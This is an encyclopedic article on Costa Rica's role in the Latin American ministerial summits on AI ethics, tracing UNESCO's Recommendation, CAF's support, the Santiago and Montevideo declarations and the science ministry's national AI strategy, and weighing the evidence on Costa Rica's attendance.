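# Costa Rica at the Latin American ministerial summits on AI ethics

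## UNESCO, CAF and Costa Rica's science ministry before the first summit

The ministerial summits on the ethics of artificial intelligence are meetings where governments of Latin America and the Caribbean agree on common positions and joint work on AI. Ministers and senior officials have met three times: in Santiago, Chile, in October 2023; in Montevideo, Uruguay, in October 2024; and in Santo Domingo, Dominican Republic, in June 2026. The meetings have the support of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. Costa Rica takes part through its Ministry of Science, Innovation, Technology and Telecommunications, known by its Spanish initials, MICITT.

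Costa Rica's dealings with UNESCO and CAF on AI began before the first summit and are based on a text that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021.

### The UNESCO Recommendation

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is a non-binding international standard. UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of all its member states, adopted it in Paris on 23 November 2021. The 193 member states did so by acclamation, according to *Inteligencia artificial, una conversación social, no técnica* (González Alarcón, 2024), a presentation given on UNESCO's behalf.

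UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has 141 paragraphs. The first part sets out values and principles, including fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight. The longer second part advises governments on applying these in eleven policy areas, including data, education, health, gender and the environment. The *Recommendation* describes AI systems as ones that process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour". The drafters chose not to give a single definition of AI because they thought it would have to change with the technology.

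Much of the advice is general, but some is specific enough to check a government's actions against. States should not use AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour. They should not give AI systems legal personality, because responsibility must always rest with a person or an organisation. People should be able to tell whether they are dealing with a living being or a machine, and to ask for a human instead.

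Two provisions are directly relevant to the later summits. Paragraph 56 encourages member states to develop national and regional AI strategies. Paragraph 60 calls for arrangements, including funds and easier travel, that bring low- and middle-income countries into international discussions of AI governance. The member states wrote in the preamble that these countries "have been underrepresented in the AI ethics debate".

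UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) requires a two-thirds majority at the General Conference to adopt a convention, but only a simple majority to adopt a recommendation. Each member state must submit either kind of text to its competent national authorities within one year of the close of the session. For the AI Recommendation, that year ended in November 2022. Member states must also report to UNESCO on what they have done, and the General Conference considers their reports. These duties are procedural. Governments can decide whether to apply the principles, because the member states agreed in the Recommendation itself to apply it "on a voluntary basis".

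Opinions differ on how much such a promise is worth. The Right to Education Initiative's *UNESCO instruments* holds that states are "politically and morally obliged" to carry out UNESCO's recommendations on education, even though they are non-binding. But Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) reports that some of the governments that adopted the ban on mass surveillance were known to use AI for this purpose. Since all 193 states could accept the text, including those whose own practice contradicted it, accepting it cannot have required much of any of them. Costa Rica's 2021 vote is therefore poor evidence of its policy, and its later dealings with UNESCO are more informative.

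### The readiness assessment

In paragraph 49 of the Recommendation, the member states tasked UNESCO with developing a method for assessing how ready a country is to apply the Recommendation, and another for assessing the ethical impact of AI technologies. The second method is applied to one AI system. UNESCO launched both in Prague on 13 December 2022, two months before Costa Rica made its own commitment.

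UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), or RAM, is a long questionnaire with five dimensions: legal, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical. Some questions call for a number, such as the distance in kilometres to the nearest data centre, the gap between men and women in internet use, or the country's publications on AI ethics per head. UNESCO also asks for descriptive answers, for example on which ministries are responsible for AI and whether the government tells people when it uses AI systems to profile them or make decisions about them in public services.

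The follow-up questions are the most useful part because they show whether a policy is actually in operation. A government that reports having a national AI strategy must then say whether the strategy has a budget, a detailed implementation plan and a body to lead the work. UNESCO also asks whether the government consulted academics, businesses and civil society when writing it, whether anyone has assessed its results, and whether it requires an impact assessment before AI is used in certain fields. Similar follow-up questions cover data protection, public purchasing and the environment.

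An assessment goes roughly as follows:

- UNESCO secures political support at a high level, so that ministries will open their doors to the assessors.
- A national team forms, with members from UNESCO, the ministry in charge of AI, other ministries, universities, civil society and business.
- An independent consultant or research organisation conducts the assessment with the team's help.
- A workshop towards the end brings in a wider group to comment on a draft report.
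- UNESCO publishes the final report, with a plan of next steps that it draws up together with the government.

The country can repeat the exercise later to measure its progress. UNESCO stresses that the exercise is not meant to rank countries, although it allows comparison on particular topics.

The method's obvious weakness is that the government being assessed helps conduct the assessment, which makes a readiness report closer to a voluntary check-up than to an audit. The government has members on the national team and may also commission the assessor. In the Netherlands, for example, two ministries commissioned the research group TNO Vector, which later published its own account, *The Netherlands scores well on UNESCO recommendation for ethical use of AI*. This involvement does not make the answers false, and many of the figures come from public databases that anyone can check.

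TNO Vector notes that Chile, the host of the first summit, was also the first country to publish a report. UNESCO's *Chile* (2023) is 57 pages long and opens with an overview of the country's laws, institutions and social conditions, drawn from the questionnaire. In November 2024, González Alarcón counted 58 countries at some stage of the process, of which only six had completed it and presented the results. Another fifteen had expressed interest.

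### The ethical impact assessment

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is mainly for officials who are about to buy an AI system, though companies and developers can use it too. UNESCO focused on purchasing because it is one of the main ways algorithms enter sensitive public services.

A welfare ministry that wanted software to sort benefit applications would first describe the system and its purpose, and say whether the people affected will be able to opt out of its results or challenge them. Officials would then have to justify using AI, stating whether they considered a way to reach the same goal without an algorithm and, if so, why they rejected it. They would also have to say whether someone could adapt the system for social scoring or mass surveillance, even if the ministry has no such plan, and who has the final say on the project.

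After these preliminary questions, the officials go through UNESCO's principles one at a time. Under fairness, they report whether anyone has tested the algorithm on different groups and whether its accuracy differed between them. Under safety, they explain how they would notice if somebody had corrupted the training data. For each possible harm, they fill in a table with how serious it would be (from "moderate/minor" to "catastrophic"), whom it would affect, how likely it is and how far it could be remedied. They must also name the extreme cases in which they would stop the system immediately.

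A purchasing team often cannot answer the form's questions because it did not build the product. UNESCO suggests putting some of them to the bidders, whose replies can then count in the choice of supplier. It also advises officials to start the form before the purchase, revisit it periodically once the system is running, and publish the result. Governments can choose whether to follow this advice, and each country has to adapt the tool to its own rules.

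At the end of a readiness assessment, UNESCO presents the impact assessment to the national team, which discusses whether to adopt it. A country could in principle do either assessment without the other.

### CAF and the letter of intent of May 2022

By the end of 2022, UNESCO had a standard and tools for applying it. In Latin America it also had a partner, CAF, with money and long-standing ties to governments. CAF is a development bank. It lends to governments and other borrowers for projects intended to raise living standards, and also pays for studies and advice. Its initials come from its original Spanish name, Corporación Andina de Fomento, and some press reports still use a version of that name.

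In a press release of 26 May 2022, CAF's executive president, Sergio Díaz-Granados, explained the bank's interest in AI ethics by saying that governments in the region need new technology to improve public management and that this technology has to meet ethical criteria (CAF, 2022). For a lender to governments, this is as much a practical concern as a moral one, because a system that treats citizens unfairly is also a bad public investment, though Díaz-Granados did not put it in those terms.

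In October 2023, CAF said it would support the process so that Latin America and the Caribbean could act as a bloc in setting AI policy. In the same statement, which appears in Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2023), it called for risks to be identified and managed quickly in a region whose countries differ in digital maturity. The Recommendation offers some support for acting as a bloc. In it, UNESCO's member states observed that poorer countries are more exposed to dominant companies in the AI market because they lack infrastructure, skilled people and regulation. A small country has little influence over such companies on its own.

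The May 2022 release announced a letter of intent between the two organisations, signed by Díaz-Granados and by Gabriela Ramos, who led UNESCO's work on AI ethics. The organisations agreed to help put the Recommendation into practice in the region. (CAF misdated the Recommendation to December 2021 instead of November.) They also pledged to create a Regional AI Ethics Council of national and local governments, which would develop methods, guidelines and training programmes to help governments apply the Recommendation.

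The two sponsors thus proposed a permanent regional body more than a year before the first summit. CAF announced no date, budget or list of members for the council, and the letter of intent could not commit any government to join. The council was still only an aim in October 2023, when the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) provided for a working group to prepare it.

### MICITT and its commitment to UNESCO

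MICITT is the Costa Rican ministry whose field is closest to the subject of the Recommendation. Its two most important officials in the history of the summits were Paula Bogantes Zamora, the minister, and Orlando Vega Quesada, the vice-minister for science, technology and innovation. The ministry's only other branch is telecommunications. MICITT's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial de Costa Rica* (2024) lists Bogantes first in its credits, as general director.

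AI was a small part of the work of Vega's vice-ministry. On one Thursday in October 2023, the vice-ministry had a hearing at the Legislative Assembly, a meeting with the social welfare institute and a working session on a national strategy for bilingualism, according to MICITT's *Agenda Octubre 2023* (2023). Bogantes later described AI as a matter for the whole state. In Bogantes Zamora and Salazar's *Gobernar la IA para acelerar el desarrollo sostenible*, a presentation with the UN's resident coordinator in Costa Rica, she called it "strategic infrastructure" and said that governing it begins with modernising the state.

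The science ministry (MICITT) began formal work with UNESCO on AI in early 2023. *Hacia una normativa sobre la inteligencia artificial (IA)* (Bustillos Ortega, Murillo Gamboa et al., 2024) dates the event "Towards an Artificial Intelligence Strategy in Costa Rica" to February of that year. MICITT organised the event with support from UNESCO and CeNAT, the national centre for high technology, and signed a letter of commitment with UNESCO there.

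The Tico Times' *In Central America, Costa Rica will be the first country to implement...* has the fullest account of the letter. MICITT and UNESCO committed to developing a national AI policy in line with the Recommendation, holding workshops alongside it, and identifying AI projects. The strategy was due in August 2023, which would have made Costa Rica the first country in Central America to have one. Centroamérica360 reported the same commitments and deadline. Both outlets used "policy" and "strategy" for what seems to be a single document, which MICITT published in 2024.

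Bogantes also promised at the event that Costa Rica would join a network of the first countries to adopt the Recommendation. Alexander Leicht, who directed UNESCO's office in San José, welcomed the country to the initiative and said UNESCO was doing the same work with several other countries.

The promised document matched what UNESCO was asking of governments generally. Paragraph 56 of the Recommendation encourages national strategies, and the first question in the legal part of the readiness questionnaire is whether the country has one. Neither news report mentions a readiness assessment or an ethical impact assessment among the things MICITT agreed to, so they don't support reading the letter as a promise to use either tool.

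CAF's role is less clear. Both outlets reported that the bank was supporting the work, but neither explained whether this meant money, consultants or only an endorsement. The Tico Times's list of organisations at the event included the Inter-American Development Bank but not CAF. Neither report mentions Vega, so his role at this stage is unknown.

Vega's vice-ministry also had an appointment with CAF consultants on Friday 20 October 2023, the last working day before the ministers met in Santiago for the first summit. MICITT's calendar lists the subject as digital transformation, a broad term for moving public services and records onto modern computer systems. The entry has no mention of AI or Santiago. It is good evidence that the ministry and the bank were in working contact that autumn, but only weakly suggests that they were preparing for the summit together.

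## The Santiago summit of October 2023

Ministers and senior officials from Latin America and the Caribbean met in Santiago on 23 and 24 October 2023 and adopted the Santiago Declaration, the founding text of the summits. (A UN conference on the information society adopted a different Santiago Declaration in November 2024.) A forum on the ethics of AI took place on the same two days. Chile's science and foreign ministries prepared the summit, with technical and financial support from UNESCO and CAF.

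Aisén Etcheverry, Chile's science minister, led the negotiations. She told reporters that the United Nations would present a proposal on the global governance of AI by December, and that it would be historic if Latin America joined that discussion as a bloc. According to Radio Nuevo Mundo, she also said that the region's countries had not worked together in this way when the internet arrived, or later with machine learning.

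### The ministers' diagnosis

The *Declaración de Santiago* opens with fourteen paragraphs on AI and the region. The ministers described AI as a chance to make their economies more productive and inclusive, but they also expected trouble for jobs, privacy and democracy. They were more specific about the region's place in the world. They warned that developing countries had been absent from, or poorly represented in, the bodies that govern technology globally. They also objected to a division of labour in which Latin Americans supply only raw data and manual annotation (labelling images or text used to train models). They wanted people in the region to take part in research and development as well.

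Both complaints came from earlier texts. In a footnote, the ministers credited the point about raw data to a declaration on AI and its impact in Latin America, dated Montevideo, 10 March 2023. That declaration came from AI researchers and is separate from the Montevideo Declaration that ministers adopted at the second summit. The ministers also drew on it for a passage about respecting cultural, economic and religious differences and not reinforcing stereotypes. They took the complaint about global governance from the UN Secretary-General's roadmap for digital cooperation. All eight footnotes in the Santiago declaration credit earlier texts, including UNESCO's Recommendation and resolutions of the UN Human Rights Council.

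Diplomats often borrow wording this way because governments agree more easily on words they have already accepted elsewhere. But the borrowing makes the declaration's influence hard to trace. If a later Costa Rican document resembles the declaration, both may have drawn on UNESCO.

The ministers gave states the leading role in regulating technology and said that companies, universities, civil society and international organisations share the duty to respect human rights. They called checks for harmful effects, and measures to prevent or repair them, an ethical minimum. But they asked for these checks only in accordance with each country's laws, so the minimum is low where the law requires little.

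### The eleven proclamations

After the diagnosis come eleven proclamations. Their wording varies a good deal in strength, so the table gives the main Spanish phrase in each.

| No. | Subject | Main wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI policies and strategies, with attention to UNESCO's Recommendation and its two assessment tools | *tendrán en cuenta* (will take into account) |
| 2 | The need for new laws and regulation | *acuerdan iniciar un análisis* (agree to begin an analysis) |
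| 3 | Public understanding of AI, skills and support for teachers | *resulta fundamental* (is fundamental) |
| 4 | Inclusion and gender equity in the design and use of AI | *promuevan* (should promote) |
| 5 | Effects on workers, especially young and vulnerable people | *es prioritario* (is a priority) |
| 6 | More investment and incentives for innovative uses | *es fundamental* (is fundamental) |
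| 7 | Evidence and detailed statistics on AI's effects on society | *deberían ahondar* (should go deeper) |
| 8 | Coordinated positions, so that the region can decide for itself | *puedan beneficiarse* (may benefit) |
| 9 | Conditions for innovation and home-grown solutions | *resulta indispensable* (is indispensable) |
| 10 | Better training data and secure, fair exchange of data | *resulta positivo* (is positive) |
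| 11 | Shared infrastructure and computing power | *es conveniente* (is advisable) |

Only the first two proclamations contain promises by governments, and both are modest. In the first, the ministers held that AI's opportunities and risks require states to promote policies, plans and strategies, and promised that countries would take UNESCO's principles and tools into account when doing so. They did not promise to write national strategies, and a government could consider the readiness assessment and decide against it without breaking the promise. The ministers also promised to involve a range of interested parties in designing and carrying out these policies.

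The second proclamation commits the signatories to start analysing whether they need new legal frameworks for AI. The analysis is meant to balance regulation that applies before harm occurs against the growth of a regional AI industry. A government that concluded from this analysis that its existing laws were enough would have complied fully.

In the other nine, the ministers called something important or expressed a wish, without saying who would do it or by when. They used their mildest words, "positive" and "advisable", for exchanging data and sharing computing power. These are the proposals that would require countries to pool resources, which may be why the negotiators agreed only to weak wording, though the text gives no reason.

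The declaration is political rather than legal. It has no ratification clause, penalties or reporting requirement, whereas UNESCO's member states must report on what they have done to implement the Recommendation.

### The working group's mandate

The ministers used firmer language in their decisions, at the end of the text. Besides agreeing to deepen regional dialogue, they settled the following:

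- They approved a working group "with a view to" an intergovernmental council on AI for Latin America and the Caribbean. The group would operate within the framework of UNESCO's Recommendation, and its purpose was to strengthen the region's capacities.
- They elected Chile to lead the group and asked it to call a working meeting in the first half of 2024.
- Each country committed itself to naming a focal point, the official who would take part on its behalf.
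- They agreed to consider asking UNESCO and CAF to go on supporting the group for two years.

The decisions to approve the group and elect Chile to lead it took effect immediately, on 24 October 2023. Naming a focal point was the clearest obligation on every other government, including Costa Rica's, although the ministers set no deadline. The wording on UNESCO and CAF is much weaker. The ministers agreed only to "evaluate requesting" (*evaluar solicitar*) two years of support, so they had not yet asked for it.

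The ministers gave no date for creating the council and did not define its powers, budget or voting rules, so a government could join the working group without accepting that the council would ever exist. They also dropped "ethics" from the name used in UNESCO and CAF's earlier letter of intent and, unlike the letter, did not mention local governments.

### Costa Rica's attendance

The declaration has no list of signatories, so the evidence that Costa Rica signed comes from Chilean reporting. Radio Nuevo Mundo reported that 20 countries signed, and it named 20 countries, including Costa Rica, whose ministers or officials in charge of digital policy took part. Since the numbers match, the participants are presumably the signatories. The list also includes El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras, but not Costa Rica's two neighbours, Nicaragua and Panama.

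The evidence from the Costa Rican side is the October 2023 calendar of Vega's vice-ministry, published by MICITT. For 23 and 24 October, it lists participation in the forum on AI ethics organised by UNESCO, CAF and the Chilean government. The entry for 24 October adds bilateral meetings with science and technology authorities from the region. It names only Carolina Gainza Cortés, under-secretary at Chile's science ministry.

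This is good evidence that the vice-ministry took part on both days. Vega himself is the most likely participant, but the calendar does not name him. It also mentions only the forum, not the ministerial summit or a signing. It is therefore unclear who signed for Costa Rica or whether Bogantes attended.

Costa Rica's contribution to the discussion is even less clear. The calendar lists no speech or proposal and gives no subject for the meeting with Gainza. Radio Nuevo Mundo quoted only Etcheverry, Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO and Sergio Díaz-Granados of CAF. The ministers' text does not attribute any passage to a particular country. Costa Rican officials may well have spoken or suggested wording, but these records contain no evidence of it.

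In the following week, the vice-ministry had a forum on AI and cybersecurity on 26 October, a review of "the decree on AI" on 27 October and a webinar on AI and child protection on 31 October. None of its calendar entries after the summit mentions Santiago or the choice of a focal point.

### The national strategy compared with the declaration

Costa Rica has a national AI strategy, as the ministers urged in their first proclamation, but the project began before the summit. MICITT had promised the strategy to UNESCO in February 2023, and the vice-ministry held working sessions on it on 2 and 10 October, shortly before the trip to Chile. MICITT was still writing it when the ministers met, so the summit could have influenced only its content.

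Readers can check this using two versions of MICITT's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial 2024-2027* (2024): a draft dated 12 March 2024 and a simplified edition for general readers dated 24 October 2024.

According to the draft, to prepare the strategy the ministry studied the country's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats in the second half of 2022, with help from the Inter-American Development Bank. Two workshops with the public and private sectors confirmed the findings. The ministry also gave examples of the laws, policies and ethical guides it had reviewed, including the Labour Code of 1943, UNESCO's Recommendation, the OECD's 2019 recommendations on AI and a 2023 Vatican guide to ethics and disruptive technologies. The list omits the Santiago Declaration, which Costa Rica had signed five months earlier. The list isn't exhaustive, but the omission is odd given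 that it includes the Vatican's guide.

The October edition contains more about international affairs than the March draft. The seventh and last theme was institutions and regulation in March and "international leadership" in October. One would expect any influence from the summit to appear under this new theme. MICITT wrote there that Costa Rica belongs to the OECD's working group on AI governance, the Global Partnership on AI and the Hiroshima AI Process, an initiative on rules for advanced AI that began in the G7. It also mentioned work on a regional AI strategy through SICA, the Central American integration system, but not the Santiago working group.

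The summit does not appear in the rest of the edition's running text either. MICITT thanked UNESCO and CAF among many other organisations, and its references include a UNESCO article on AI in Costa Rica from September 2023, but not the declaration, published a month later.

Like the ministers in Santiago, MICITT wanted human oversight, transparency, data protection and equal treatment for women, and it worried that automation might displace workers. It said its principles came from the country's existing commitments, especially UNESCO's Recommendation and the OECD's principles. The ministers in Santiago had also used the Recommendation, so MICITT's principles would probably overlap with the declaration even if nobody at the ministry had consulted it.

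MICITT's principles differed from the ministers' in putting peace first. MICITT also discouraged the use of AI for military purposes, a subject the ministers had not raised, and sorted AI systems into four levels of risk, following the European Union's AI Act. It said the country should prohibit systems at the highest level, such as social scoring and mass facial recognition for surveillance. High-risk systems in fields such as health, education and justice would need human supervision, outside audits and a detailed impact assessment before use. These requirements have a similar purpose to UNESCO's ethical impact assessment, which the ministers had promised to take into account. However, MICITT did not name UNESCO's tool and credited its approach to the United States, the European Union, the OECD and the Hiroshima process.

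MICITT consulted widely, as the first proclamation asks. It held workshops for the draft and reported that government, business, universities and civil society had validated the strategy. The March draft also proposed a permanent executive committee, with a seat each for MICITT, the private sector, academia, civil society and education. The running text of the October edition omits this committee. It puts MICITT's research and innovation directorate in charge and describes the other groups as partners with whom the directorate should work closely.

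#### Was there a readiness assessment?

In *What AI Could Mean for Learning, Farming, Healthcare and Jobs in Costa Rica*, Salazar Canelos, the UN's resident coordinator in the country, wrote that the UN had supported assessments of Costa Rica's AI readiness and that these informed the national strategy. This sounds like a reference to UNESCO's method, but he did not name the method or the UN agency responsible. He may instead have meant a diagnosis of the country's AI landscape made with AILA, a UN Development Programme tool, which Salazar and Bogantes listed among the UN's contributions in their joint presentation.

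In describing its own preparation, MICITT attributes the diagnosis to the study with the Inter-American Development Bank, not to either tool. The main text of the October edition does not mention a UNESCO readiness assessment either. Some UN assessment probably took place, but there is no firm basis for saying that Costa Rica had completed UNESCO's.

### The search for new legal frameworks

The second proclamation calls for an analysis of whether the country needs new law. MICITT's March 2024 draft comes close to providing one. In the introduction, MICITT wrote that Costa Rica must analyse whether its current rules are sufficient or need changing. An annex lists the Costa Rican laws and international treaties that protect each of ten rights and principles, from human dignity to explainability.

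In the draft, MICITT also says that the current data protection law lacks the precautionary measures and penalties needed to deal with misuse of personal data. The ministry welcomed a proposed reform's coverage of biometric data and automated decisions, but found ambiguities, omissions and contradictions in the bill.

This is the best evidence of a link with Santiago, since the draft appeared five months after the summit and its introduction nearly repeats the question the ministers had agreed to study. It is still weak evidence, because the passage on data protection belongs to a chapter on the findings of the 2022 study, although the drafters added some later material, and any government writing an AI strategy would probably ask whether its laws were adequate. The decree that the vice-ministry reviewed on 27 October 2023 is also weak evidence, because work on a text ready for review three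 days after the forum had probably begun before it.

The first line of action in MICITT's *Plan de Acción Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial Costa Rica 2024-2027* (2025) is to propose an ethical and regulatory framework for the use, adoption and development of AI. So in August 2025, the date of this version, MICITT had yet to propose the framework, and the plan's period runs to 2027.

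In the Legislative Assembly, deputies had introduced bill 23.771, the *Ley de Regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial en Costa Rica* (2024), in May 2023, five months before the summit. The Assembly's committee on science, technology and education issued a favourable majority report on 12 September 2024, which recommends the bill to the full Assembly but does not make it law. A second AI bill, number 24.484, appears from its file number to have come later, and its status is unclear. Neither bill is evidence that the government kept its promise in Santiago, because the ministers there spoke for governments and could not commit a legislature.

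## The working group in 2024 and the Montevideo summit

The working group held a session within three months of the Santiago summit, and Costa Rica appears to have taken part. MICITT's calendar for Vega lists a meeting on 16 January 2024 to prepare for the session of the working group on AI ethics in Latin America and the Caribbean. It also lists a working session on 18 January with the regional group, which the entry links to UNESCO and CAF.

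Unlike the October 2023 calendar, this one has Vega's name on it, so it is better evidence of his personal involvement. It doesn't list the topics or the other participants, or show whether Vega was Costa Rica's focal point. The session may have been the working meeting that Chile was due to call in the first half of 2024, or only a preliminary one.

Vice-minister Vega dealt with both the regional group and the national strategy within about two weeks in January. MICITT held workshops to write and validate the strategy on 24, 26 and 31 January.

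The group's main product that year was a roadmap for joint work, the *Hoja de Ruta de Inteligencia Artificial Ética* (2024). According to the roadmap, the participating countries chose the priorities by consultation, considering the feasibility of each and the technical help available. A Costa Rican focal point would have had a say in this, but the document does not name the focal points or credit any proposal to a particular country.

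### Colombia's summit in Cartagena

On 8 and 9 August 2024, Colombia's ministry of information and communications technologies, MinTIC, hosted a separate ministerial summit on AI in Cartagena. It had a wider scope than the UNESCO–CAF meetings. MinTIC's *Guía Técnica y Metodológica para el Desarrollo de Paneles* (2024) sets out three themes: education, governance, and the conditions for developing AI. UNESCO and CAF supported the event and sent speakers.

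The governments that adopted the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024) linked it to the Santiago process. They praised the first summit and its working group, and expected the Montevideo summit to consolidate the region's efforts. They also wanted to influence the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation due in September. The OECD's *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias*, an entry in its database of AI policies, also treats the declaration as part of the Santiago process. Cartagena is best understood as a contribution to that process rather than one of its summits. The ministers who met in Montevideo two months later did not name the Cartagena declaration in their own.

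MICITT's *Informes y Acuerdos de viaje 2024* (2024), the ministry's travel register, shows that Vega left for Cartagena on 7 August and returned on 10 August. MinTIC paid for his flights, local transport and expenses.

*Cumbre Ministerial Latinoamericana y del Caribe por la Inteligencia Artificial*, the agenda from the Colombian ministry MinTIC, listed Vega for the round table on governance on 9 August. Esther Kuisch-Laroche, UNESCO's regional director, was to moderate. The guide had two questions for the participants: which models of governance and regulation their countries had adopted or planned to, and how they would balance regulation with innovation. Vega could have answered both from MICITT's March draft of the national strategy.

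It is not known whether Vega spoke at the round table, which had eighty minutes for about a dozen participants. The organisers planned to choose the speakers when it began. MinTIC had scheduled the declaration's adoption for 9:15 that morning, two hours before the round table, so anything Vega said there probably came too late to change the text.

The seventeen countries named in the declaration, including Costa Rica, committed mostly to exchanging knowledge and good practice, for example on computing capacity and on building AI models in Spanish and Portuguese. They recognised the value of standard assessments, such as UNESCO's readiness assessment and a similar UN Development Programme method. They also promised to work towards coordinated positions in international forums. Prensa Latina reported that ministers and deputy ministers from nineteen countries attended, two more than the declaration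 names, so attendance at such a summit does not prove that a country adopted the final text.

### The Montevideo Declaration

UNESCO and CAF held their second summit in Montevideo on 3 and 4 October 2024, organising it with Agesic, Uruguay's agency for electronic government. The first day consisted of talks and panels, and the ministers held their own session on the second morning. The programme in CAF's *Second Ministerial Summit on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) allowed less than two hours for countries to present their progress and priorities, forty minutes for the roadmap and fifteen for approving the declaration and agreeing on the next venue. Officials had presumably settled both texts in advance, and the roadmap's version is dated 2 October, the day before the summit.

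The Santiago declaration was mainly about AI and its risks, while the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024) deals more with how governments would continue to work together.

The ministers made the working group a place for "permanent dialogue and periodic meetings". They instructed it to coordinate the roadmap, propose revisions and write its own terms of reference, the rules for how it operates. The group had evidently worked for its first year without agreed rules. The ministers also made the summits annual, but the third took place in June 2026, twenty months after the Montevideo summit.

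UNESCO and CAF became the group's technical secretariat. In Santiago, the ministers had agreed only to consider asking the two organisations for support. In Montevideo, they thanked both organisations for offering to continue as secretariat and to provide technical and financial help. The declaration does not specify an amount of money or an end date.

Uruguay took over leadership of the group from Chile and was also to settle the procedures for carrying out the roadmap. The ministers set no term for this role. When the Uruguayan president's office authorised travel to the Santo Domingo summit, it said Uruguay still held the group's presidency.

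The declaration left each government in control of its own AI policy. In the preamble, the ministers emphasised "the power of each country to establish its policies" according to its interests, priorities and laws. They added that regional and global governance still mattered, but they created no way for the group to overrule a member, so Costa Rica could support the declaration without changing its national strategy.

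The ministers also called UNESCO's readiness assessment useful and expressed interest in carrying it out in every country of the region to produce a regional diagnosis. It is unclear whether Costa Rica had completed one. Muñoz (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial*, lists Costa Rica among thirteen countries in the region that had "implemented" the Recommendation and its assessment method. But González Alarcón counted only six completed assessments worldwide that same month, so Muñoz must have included countries still working on theirs. His list is some evidence that Costa Rica had begun an assessment, but not that it had finished.

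### The missing council

Neither the Montevideo Declaration nor the roadmap mentions the intergovernmental council that the working group was originally meant to prepare, and the ministers gave no reason for leaving it out.

The declaration suggests some possible reasons. The ministers wanted to protect national authority over policy, which a council might have appeared to threaten. They also wanted to avoid duplicating work, and asked the group to coordinate with the existing initiatives eLAC (the region's digital agenda) and Red GEALC (its network on electronic government). Another permanent institution would have added to the overlap.

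Governments may also have decided that they no longer needed a council. A permanent working group with regular summits and a secretariat could do much of the same work without a founding agreement or a budget of its own. This seems the most likely explanation, but it is an inference from the arrangements the governments chose. The declaration does not reject a council, so they may only have postponed it. Costa Rica's view is unknown.

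### The 2024–2025 roadmap

The ministers approved a roadmap with eleven products in five areas.

| Area | Products |
|---|---|
| Governance and regulation | A survey of AI rules and governance models in the region; a method for designing regulation; a subgroup on disinformation amplified by AI |
| Talent and the future of work | A framework for AI literacy; workshops for government leaders |
| Protection of vulnerable groups | Exchanges on women in AI and a guide to including gender in policy; a study of racism and discrimination in AI for public security |
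| Environment, sustainability and climate change | A guide to using AI for disaster resilience and conservation; a study of AI's environmental risks |
| Infrastructure | A study of demand for high-performance computing; recommendations on governing data used to train algorithms |

The general deadline was twelve months, with more time allowed for the recommendations on training data. Most of the products are studies, guides or methods. For example, the ministers in Santiago had called shared computing infrastructure advisable, and the roadmap provides for a study of current and potential demand, which would also examine how countries could finance and use such infrastructure together. The study is a reasonable first step, but the roadmap does not commit anyone to build the infrastructure.

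The wording is more specific in some areas than in the Santiago Declaration. The study on discrimination, for example, covers biases in systems used for public security, and how gender, ethnicity and income combine to make people more vulnerable. The environmental study covers water and electricity use, greenhouse gas emissions, and ways to reduce them through more efficient models and equipment.

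#### One product from aim to activity

The working group planned a method that governments could use to design their own AI rules and supervise compliance with them. It did not propose a model law for every country to copy. The aim was to prevent harm and reduce risks while supporting innovation and respecting human rights.

Interested countries could form a subgroup to take the work forward. Participants would agree on a timetable setting out the scope of the product, intermediate milestones and who would be involved. UNESCO and CAF would provide technical and financial support and, once the method was ready, help countries apply it on request.

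The product also included annual reports on how countries were using tools, including UNESCO's readiness and ethical impact assessments. The working group would check progress every six months and present the results to the next summit for endorsement.

MICITT had an obvious use for this method, since it had not yet proposed a regulatory framework for Costa Rica. But it had to request help in applying the method, and there is no evidence that it did.

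#### Who was responsible for the work

The roadmap does not assign tasks to Costa Rica or any other country by name. The region's governments and the working group were to lead the work together, with support from UNESCO and CAF. The roadmap also provides for publishing countries' AI policies, programmes and projects on UNESCO's online observatory, but does not specify who must submit them.

Specific assignments may have come later. The summit programme set aside time on 4 October to form thematic groups, and the timetables were supposed to identify those involved in each product. Costa Rica could have joined or offered to lead a group at that stage, but the roadmap alone does not show whether it did.

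Shared responsibility probably made the roadmap easier to approve, because no government had to accept a particular job. It also made it harder to hold anyone accountable for a late product. Muñoz describes Latin American AI initiatives as mostly declaratory and non-binding, and the roadmap largely fits that description despite its deadlines and progress checks.

### Did Costa Rica attend the Montevideo summit?

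The Montevideo Declaration does not list participants or signatories. Other records are incomplete, and none shows that a Costa Rican official attended the summit.

The most direct evidence that Costa Rica did not attend is the OECD's entry on the declaration, which names fifteen countries but not Costa Rica. However, that list may be partial. The entry introduces it with "Countries include", and it omits Argentina and Guyana, although CAF's programme has government speakers from both. *2nd UNESCO Ministerial Summit*, by Telefónica, which took part, also puts the number of countries at more than twenty, though that figure may include countries outside the region, such as the United States.

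CAF's programme lists no Costa Rican speaker. This is only weak evidence that Costa Rica was absent, because the programme lists no speakers from Cuba or Curaçao either, and the OECD names both as participants. The programme also gives no names for the ministerial dialogue on the second day, when each country was supposed to present its progress and priorities.

MICITT's travel register contains no trip to the summit. It lists eight trips by Vega in 2024, none between his return from Cartagena on 10 August and his departure for Spain on 27 October. One MICITT official, Eliana Ulate Brenes, was in Uruguay the week of the summit for a dialogue on data governance between the European Union and Latin America and the Caribbean, but she returned on 2 October, the day before the summit began. Extending her stay would have been a low-cost way for the ministry to send somebody, but the register shows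 no such change.

Six travel agreements (073, 075, 081, 085, 099 and 100) are missing from the register. A trip to Montevideo for 3 October would fit at 073 or 075, because agreement 072 is for a trip that began on 29 September, 074 for one that began on 30 September, and 076 for one that began on 11 October. The missing numbers could also belong to cancelled trips, although those usually stay in the register, marked as cancelled.

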